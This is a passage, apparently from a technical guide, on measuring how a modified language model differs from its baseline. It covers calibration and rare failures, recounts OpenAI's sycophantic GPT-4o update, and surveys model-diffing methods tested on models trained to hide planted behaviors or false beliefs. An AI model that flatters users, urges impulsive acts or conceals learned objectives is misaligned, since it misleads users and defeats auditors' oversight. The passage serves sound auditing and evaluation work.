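A tester can calculate the same kind of range for a win rate. If a judge refuses to compare 100 of 1,000 pairs and the modified model wins 55% of the rest, its win rate is 49.5% if every missing verdict counts against it and 59.5% if every one counts in its favor, so it may not actually be ahead. The tester should also check which pairs are missing, because if the judge mostly refuses medical pairs, the win rate is weak evidence about medical quality.

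### Losses that an average hides

#### Rare severe failures

If severe failures rise from 1 reply in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and each lowers a reply's score by eight points out of ten, the mean score falls by only 0.016 points. A test that finds no severe failures in 1,000 prompts can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 1,000, and reliably detecting this rise would take roughly 8,000 prompts for each model. Counting severe failures separately and testing prompts that are likely to cause them is more efficient. The GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and even that would be easy to miss in an average.

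#### Reduced variety

Suppose a writer asks for a character's name many times. The baseline chooses evenly among ten names, while the modified model gives one name 90% of the time and a second name otherwise. Two replies match 10% of the time for the baseline and 82% of the time for the modified model. If every name is equally good, ratings stay the same, and a pairwise judge sees only one reply from each model. To measure the loss of variety, testers have to sample several replies to each prompt, using the same temperature for both models, and compare each model's replies with one another. The loss hardly matters to someone who asks once, but it does to a teacher who needs 200 different practice questions.

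#### Worse calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Testers group the answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. If both models get the same 80 of 100 questions right, but the baseline always reports 80% confidence and the modified model 99%, the errors are 0 and 0.19. Accuracy is the same and no answer flipped, but the user can no longer tell from the model's confidence that one answer in five needs correcting. A judge that rewards a confident tone might even prefer the modified model.

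#### Errors in long outputs

Small errors can build up over a long reply, which may partly explain why von Rad and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama lost more on math than on multiple-choice questions. A single rating for a long reply doesn't show where it went wrong, and a judge may miss one bad line in a 2,000-word report. For tasks with checkable steps, testers can record where the first error occurs and compare the share of replies that are still correct after 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. If the two models start out equally accurate and the modified one falls behind later, the modification has harmed long outputs, even if the models' average scores on short prompts are equal.

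## Finding differences that no test was written for

All the measurements so far require someone to decide in advance what to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, a change that none of the release tests covered. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

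Before the release, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the test results over these impressions and released the update.

OpenAI had no test that measured flattery directly. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had also added the thumbs ratings to the signals the model was trained to maximize. If users favor flattery, it would have raised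 the model's scores in both training and testing. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account adds that several changes had each looked beneficial alone and may have caused the problem only in combination.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavior problems to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes. A sycophancy test should catch another model that flatters people, but it won't catch changes in other behavior that no one thought to test for.

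Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two models without naming them in advance. A tester can compare the models' replies, their logits or their internal activations.

### Comparing replies

The simplest approach is to have a language model read both models' replies and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in six steps:

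1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Ask a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies and to note which model shows each property more strongly.
3. Hide the models' names, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic, and let a clustering program group similar differences.
4. Ask the language model to summarize each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
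5. Restore the names and assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences point to. Discard the group if that model's share is below 65%.
6. Ask a judge which reply in each pair fits the hypothesis better, without telling it which answer to expect. Discard hypotheses that its verdicts contradict.

They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features. Many of these features respond to one recognizable thing, such as legal language. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads all the replies, and the method selects the features that respond much more often to one model's replies than to the other's. A language model then turns those features into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues also gave Llama the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after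 "Should I hurt my friend?"

#### What makes a discovered difference useful

Kempf and colleagues propose three criteria for a good hypothesis. The first is generalization, which means that the hypothesis also holds on new prompts. They test it on 500 prompts that played no part in forming the hypothesis. Let C be the number of prompts on which the judge sees the behavior more strongly in the predicted model, W the number on which it sees it more strongly in the other model, and n the total. Then

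$$\text{frequency}=\frac{C+W}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

Earlier work combined the two as (C − W)/n, which loses information just as the net difference does. A behavior scores 0.1 if it appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model. It also scores 0.1 if it appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. A tester should report both numbers, because the first behavior could be rare but dangerous and the second only a slight tendency.

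The other criteria are interestingness, meaning how much the difference would matter if it were real, and abstraction, which runs from single characters to general habits of reasoning. Three language models rate each difference on both from 1 to 5. Kempf and colleagues average the ratings but warn that the absolute scores are hard to interpret. Wording seems to matter a lot, since "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" got 2.67 for interestingness, while a longer description of similar behavior got 4.33.

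#### How the two methods compared

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on three pairs of models. One was Qwen-2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Another was Gemma-2-9B and a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The last was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where nobody knew the answer in advance. These are some of the hypotheses that the simpler method produced:

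| Modified model | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky finance | Gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen, risky finance | Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma, female user | Often states false details | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini, preview release | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini, preview release | Uses headings and clear sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

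The harmful-advice result shows why accuracy should be reported with its sample size. A frequency of 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500, so even with a perfect score on those 17, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The simpler method described behavior more abstractly than the autoencoder method, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 compared with 2.4 to 3.5. For Gemini, the simpler method reported that the preview release "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. Only the simpler method detected that the average length of Qwen's replies fell from 495.8 tokens to 68.1 after fine-tuning.

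"Similar" is a loose description here because some of the averages cover few hypotheses (15 for the autoencoder method on Gemma) and the study did not include an equivalence test. On Gemini, the autoencoder method was more accurate, at 72.3% compared with 63.4%. Even so, a tester has little reason to start with the more complicated method.

Both methods missed the hidden assumption about the user's gender. The fine-tuned Gemma showed it when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but a rating model judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts suitable for revealing it. When Kempf and colleagues collected 200 replies from each model to each of those 57 prompts, fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. Neither method could have found much in those replies, so a tester who is worried about a particular behavior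 has to include prompts that bring it out.

#### Looking where KL is high

Kempf and colleagues also tried to find differences by looking for the tokens where the two Gemini releases disagreed most. They fed the same replies to both and scored each position i as

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i}+H_{2,i}}$$

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two next-token distributions, which measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by them favors positions where both models are confident but disagree. From each high-scoring position, they had both models write 20 short continuations, then asked a language model to describe the differences.

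The method found real disagreements, but nearly all were about formatting or minor wording. At one position, the preview release always began a formula with two dollar signs and the stable release with one. At another, one release wrote a heading where the other used bold text. A change in tone probably shifts many words slightly and few words a lot, so a search for the largest disagreements would miss it.

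### Comparing logits

KL also gives almost no weight to words that are very unlikely under both models. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in a sentence about train timetables from one in a billion to one in a million. This adds practically nothing to KL, and users will almost never see the word. But its log-probability has risen by 6.9, which is a strong hint that the training data was about cake.

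Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such hints. They feed ordinary web text to both models and calculate, for every token v in the vocabulary after every prefix x,

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{modified}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{baseline}}(x)$$

where ℓ is the logit. At each position, they record the K tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. The tokens with the highest counts describe the modification. They recommend 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and a K of 100, which makes 30,000 lists. A second version uses non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that groups tokens whose logits rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, it produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, which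 came from the headings in the training documents.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a claim that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate even when chocolate is inappropriate. The tokens it found depended on the text used. With Spanish and multilingual text, it found color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

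However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list could infer from "chocolate" that recipes might be worth testing, but not what the model had learned about them. Broad words such as "math" and "Tech" also count as matches, and some of these may be coincidences. The method is therefore most useful for choosing what to ask the model next, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as a first step in an audit.

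### Comparing activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the two models' internal activations using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 web texts through both models and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text. They then subtract the original model's activations from the modified model's and average over the texts, which gives one vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. One tool translates a vector into the words it most resembles. They also add a multiple of the vector to the modified model's activations while that model generates text, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

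One of their test models had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 models with a known training objective. An automated investigator built on GPT-5 received the activation results and could send five prompts to each model and its original. It identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models. An investigator with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

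#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns a single list of features and a vector for each feature in each model, then reconstructs both models' activations from them. If feature i has the vector dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B, the ratio of their lengths

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

is near 1 for a feature found only in A, near 0 for one found only in B, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

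Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but their training favors shared features because those help reconstruct both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve some features for each model and prevent the other from using them. In a simulation with 102 known differences, this version generally found more of them than the standard one but also produced more false positives.

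Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to expect ideological differences. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

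Most features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied between training runs. Across three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one appeared twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders to screen for possible differences, which testers then verify by other means.

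They also suggest that model diffing might have flagged the flattery in the GPT-4o update before its release. But that update was a further round of training on an existing model, and they report that their method can struggle to compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrow fine-tuning changes activations rarely and slightly, so a crosscoder can miss the change and still reconstruct both models' activations well. The paper's version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. On ten models with planted behaviors, it matched the Activation Difference Lens, which only requires averaging and subtracting activations.

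The access a tester has may settle the choice of method:

| Method | Access to the compared models |
|---|---|
| Language model reads replies | Replies only |
| Sparse autoencoder in a third model | Replies only |
| High-KL positions | Probabilities of at least the top tokens, for text the tester supplies |
| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary, and a shared tokenizer |
| Activation Difference Lens | Internal activations, and the ability to alter them |
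| Crosscoders | Internal activations for millions of tokens |

An outside customer comparing two releases of a closed model can usually use only the first two. The developer can use all of them.

### Checking that a method finds real differences

A method that looks for unknown differences can fail by missing real ones or by reporting false ones.

Researchers can measure how often a method misses differences by planting some themselves. They train a known behavior into a copy of the baseline, run the method without giving it any information about that behavior, and check whether it finds it. Both reply-based methods missed the hidden gender assumption, which was planted this way. A reported difference can also be real even if nobody intended it, as with the fine-tuned Qwen's shorter replies.

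A tester can estimate how many false differences a reply-based method reports by giving it two sets of the baseline's replies, labeled as though they came from different models. A language model asked for differences will probably name some anyway. If the method reports 20 differences between the real pair and 5 between the two baseline sets, perhaps a quarter of the 20 are false. This check is less useful for Diff Mining, because a model's logits are the same each time, apart from rounding, while any fine-tuning changes them at least slightly. A better control for Diff Mining is a copy of the baseline fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless data.

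Methods that examine a model's internals can also give false alarms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the direction representing a feature can drift during training. A comparison may then report that a feature has disappeared when the model still represents it, but differently. Strengthening or weakening the feature and observing the model's replies helps show whether it affects behavior.

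Finally, a hypothesis needs to be confirmed on prompts other than the ones that suggested it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has one language model propose a difference after reading about 20 pairs of replies. Without being told which of the compared models wrote each reply, a second language model scores other replies from 0 to 100 on how well they fit the description of one compared model rather than the other. A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether one model's replies tend to score higher.

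Because the procedure tests many hypotheses, it also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. If it accepts 40 differences, about two would be false. This correction is more lenient than Bonferroni and Holm, which limit the chance of even one false finding, but it suits a search whose results will be tested again.

### Whether research models are too easy to read

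Researchers usually plant a behavior by fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples about one subject, while a real update mixes many subjects and aims. A method that finds the planted behavior may therefore fail on a real update.

Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, and much of their evidence supports it. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on cake documents learns to represent cake everywhere. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Training on a broader field left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none.

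They also mixed ordinary web text into the training data. With equal amounts of web text and false documents, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5. But some of the models had also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the trace disappeared. In Llama 3.2 1B, one part web text to ten parts false documents was enough to remove the trace, but the model's acceptance of the false facts also fell.

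Diff Mining depends less on such strong traces. Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to twice as much web text as false documents, and Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture. It also worked on the model that had been trained to hide its 52 false claims. Researchers still planted every behavior in these harder tests, whereas a real update might change hundreds of things slightly.

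The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning and is weak evidence about the chance of catching another case like GPT-4o. The two Gemini releases are a more realistic test. The reply-based methods found changes between them that Google had not documented, but these were mostly in style and formatting. Without a list of the true differences, nobody can tell what the methods missed.

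### Turning a discovery into a measurement

OpenAI's expert testers had already sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but they had no number to weigh against the good test results. Turning a vague impression, or the output of a diffing method, into such a number takes four steps.

The first is a hypothesis that someone could prove wrong. "When a user describes a risky plan and asks for an opinion, the new version more often praises the plan without mentioning a risk" specifies both a situation and a behavior, whereas "The new version feels off" specifies neither. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions that require a language model to specify both. They also forbid it from calling a habit a failure to follow instructions unless the model being evaluated broke an explicit instruction.

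The second step is to write new prompts that fit the situation, such as 400 risky plans, without reusing the conversations that suggested the hypothesis.

Next, the tester measures the rate in each model. Both models answer all 400 prompts, and a judge who doesn't know which model wrote a reply decides whether it praises the plan without mentioning a risk. Suppose the results are:

| | Modified model praises | Modified model doesn't | Total |
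|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline praises | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Baseline doesn't | 70 | 282 | 352 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The rate is 12% for the baseline and 25% for the modified model.

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 17 points. Whoever decides about release can now weigh this finding alongside a math score.

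The result applies only to the situation in the hypothesis. If users ask for an opinion on a risky plan in 2% of conversations, the change affects only about 0.26% of all replies.

The judge needs a precise definition of the behavior. When Kempf and colleagues measured the gender assumption, two nearly identical replies advised modest clothing in Morocco "especially for women", but the same judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user. Two judges also disagreed about which model made the assumption more often in English. When the behavior produces a fixed pattern in the text, a simple search is more reliable than a judge. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change in Gemini's formatting by counting tables, and found that the share of replies containing one rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.
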